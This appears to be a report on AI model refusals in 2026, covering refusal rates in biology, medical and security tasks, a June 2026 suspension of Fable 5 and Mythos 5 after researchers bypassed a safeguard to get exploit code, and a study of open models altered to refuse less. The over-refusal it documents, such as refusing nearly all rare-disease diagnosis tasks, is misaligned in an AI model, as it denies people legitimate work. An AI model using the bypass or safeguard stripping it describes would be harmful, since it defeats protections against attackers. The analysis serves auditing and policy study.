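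Refusals still seriously hindered research biologists in September. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Fable 5.1 more than 10,000 times and found that it answered only 7 of 100 tasks in one test of drug development. It never refused work on model organisms such as mice and zebrafish, but refused some analyses of how human genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug.

Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came partway through a task, typically after the model had run four commands. Many came just after it had opened a data file. The refusal rate also depended on the software around the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of tasks in a program called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. An auditor should therefore test the product that people use.

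| Test in 2026 | Model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Practice attacks | Fable 5 | 117 of 117 |
| Practice attacks, before verification | GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 |
| Investigating an intrusion | Fable 5 | 5 of 93 |
| Rare-disease diagnosis | Fable 5 | 1,115 of 1,122 |
| Medical licensing questions | Fable 5 | 222 of 1,273 |
| Mental health conversations | Fable 5 | 3 of 610 |
| Mental health conversations | Opus 5 | 10 of 610 |

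No single number could summarise these results, because the rate for "medical questions" could be 0.5% or 99.4% depending on which patients the questions were about.

### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026, a US government order that applied to some users of two AI models cut off every user. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. On 12 June the government barred every foreign national from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

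The order effectively contained a very large exception, because Americans could lawfully keep using the models. But it applied immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans covered by the exception.

On 26 June, the government approved a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

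Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Its tests supported its view of the danger, since every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the government's side is hard to judge. Pausing a powerful new model for a few days while experts examine a reported bypass can be sensible. Using nationality to decide who keeps access is harder to defend, because nationality reveals very little about whether someone intends to attack a computer system.

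The cost then moved to programmers, because Anthropic's fix for the bypass flagged more of their harmless requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares scores from before and after, with blocked requests going to Opus 4.8:

| Task | June launch | July return |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from system records | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Connecting software systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Professional office work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

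A stricter cybersecurity classifier would cause a loss concentrated in debugging, though something else could have changed between the two releases. Fable 5 still beat Opus 4.8 on the coding tests overall, so programmers were better off with it, but they lost some debugging performance to a fix for a problem they hadn't created.

Customers may also face new checks. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company that adopts such controls would have to ask its staff about their citizenship before letting them use a chatbot.

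### Who pays

The studies measure refusals and test scores, with hardly any measurement of lost income, delayed treatment or abandoned research. Most claims about who suffers most are therefore plausible but unproven.

| Group | Evidence | Plausible but unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Older models refused about 12% of requests in a defence competition | Weaker training, lost competition points |
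| Independent researchers | Published rules exclude individuals from some access tiers | Lost bounties, research that nobody does |
| Small clinics | Opus 5 refused some clinicians' requests, but nobody has compared clinics by size | Time spent on applications or on finding answers elsewhere |
| People without accepted documents | Providers require identity documents for some programs | Exclusion of qualified people |
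| Users outside the US | US organizations regained Mythos 5 first | Reluctance to depend on a model that could disappear |
| Patients losing their speech | Individual cases only | A voice that nobody can record later |

Users pay for some blocked requests. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model produces any output, but not for those its cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and applies where false positives are rarest. If a block comes midway through an answer, the user pays for the request and the part already written, so a biologist can pay for an analysis that stops before reaching a result.

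The language of a question makes a small difference to how often models refuse. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English or German, 1.5% (six questions) in Swahili and 2% (eight questions) in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused almost none in any language. For someone who writes in Zulu, a poor answer is probably a greater risk than a refusal.

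Applying for an exception is likely to burden small users more, because much of the work is the same for every applicant. If an application takes 20 hours, a firm with 75 users spends 16 minutes per user, while a freelancer spends all 20 hours on one. A large firm can also have its lawyers read the terms and can keep a second provider's model ready, which a village doctor or a student usually can't do.

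People without accepted documents may not appear in any of this data. A refugee who trained as a security analyst, or someone whose passport has expired, may never start an application that asks for a government ID, so the provider would have no rejection to count. The provider would have to work with a university or professional body to find out how many people this affects, and the same organization might be able to vouch for them.

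Delay matters most where the loss is permanent. An analyst whose access returns after 19 days can resume work, though the intruders may have done their damage by then. A patient whose speech deteriorates while they retry a failed consent check can no longer make as clear a recording. Nobody seems to have counted these patients, but even if they are few, an auditor shouldn't average their loss with that of a programmer who waited an extra minute.

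Users also can't always see what caused a refusal. Anthropic says its checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory, so text that a user never typed can trigger a block. Something similar may explain the complaint in The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Rewording a request won't help if the trigger is in a file, so the provider should tell the user where the trigger was.

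### Whether attackers escape the cost

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders while attackers use models without safeguards. For much everyday work, the newer evidence supports this argument. In the practice attacks, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused. It solved 86.4% of the challenges, almost as many as GPT-5.6 Sol after verification, for about $1.45 each. An attacker who needs only that level of help loses little when a safeguarded model refuses.

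Removing a model's safeguards doesn't reliably make it a good attacker, however. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four fairly small open models with versions that outsiders had altered to refuse less. Each attempted 30 security tasks on practice code. The altered version of the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original. But the altered Qwen model's success rate was lower than the original's, at 2% compared with 5.3%, and the altered Llama model couldn't use the tools properly. No version solved the hardest tasks, which were to prove that a flaw could be triggered or that a patch had fixed it.

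David and Gervais also found no refusals in the Gemma 31B runs, so visible refusals don't explain why the original model did worse. The gap appeared on ordinary coding tasks too. An attacker would do better to choose a stronger open model than to strip the safeguards from a weak one.

The main reply to Campbell and colleagues is that the strongest capabilities aren't available without safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of skills such as exploit development, Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5, with its cybersecurity classifiers on, performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic took these measurements itself, but the practice attacks don't contradict them, because GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of those challenges, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

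Refusals mainly burden defenders when open models do the task well, but they burden attackers too when the task needs the best model available. Attackers who want that model have to spend time on jailbreaks or steal someone's account. Defenders can also switch to open models, as Hugging Face did during a break-in to its systems. But running a large one takes expensive hardware, and a bank or hospital may forbid its staff to use models it hasn't approved, a restriction criminals don't face.

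An auditor can find out which case applies by giving each refused request to the best open model. If an expert judges the open model's answer good enough to act on, the refusal delayed a legitimate user and would have hindered an attacker very little.
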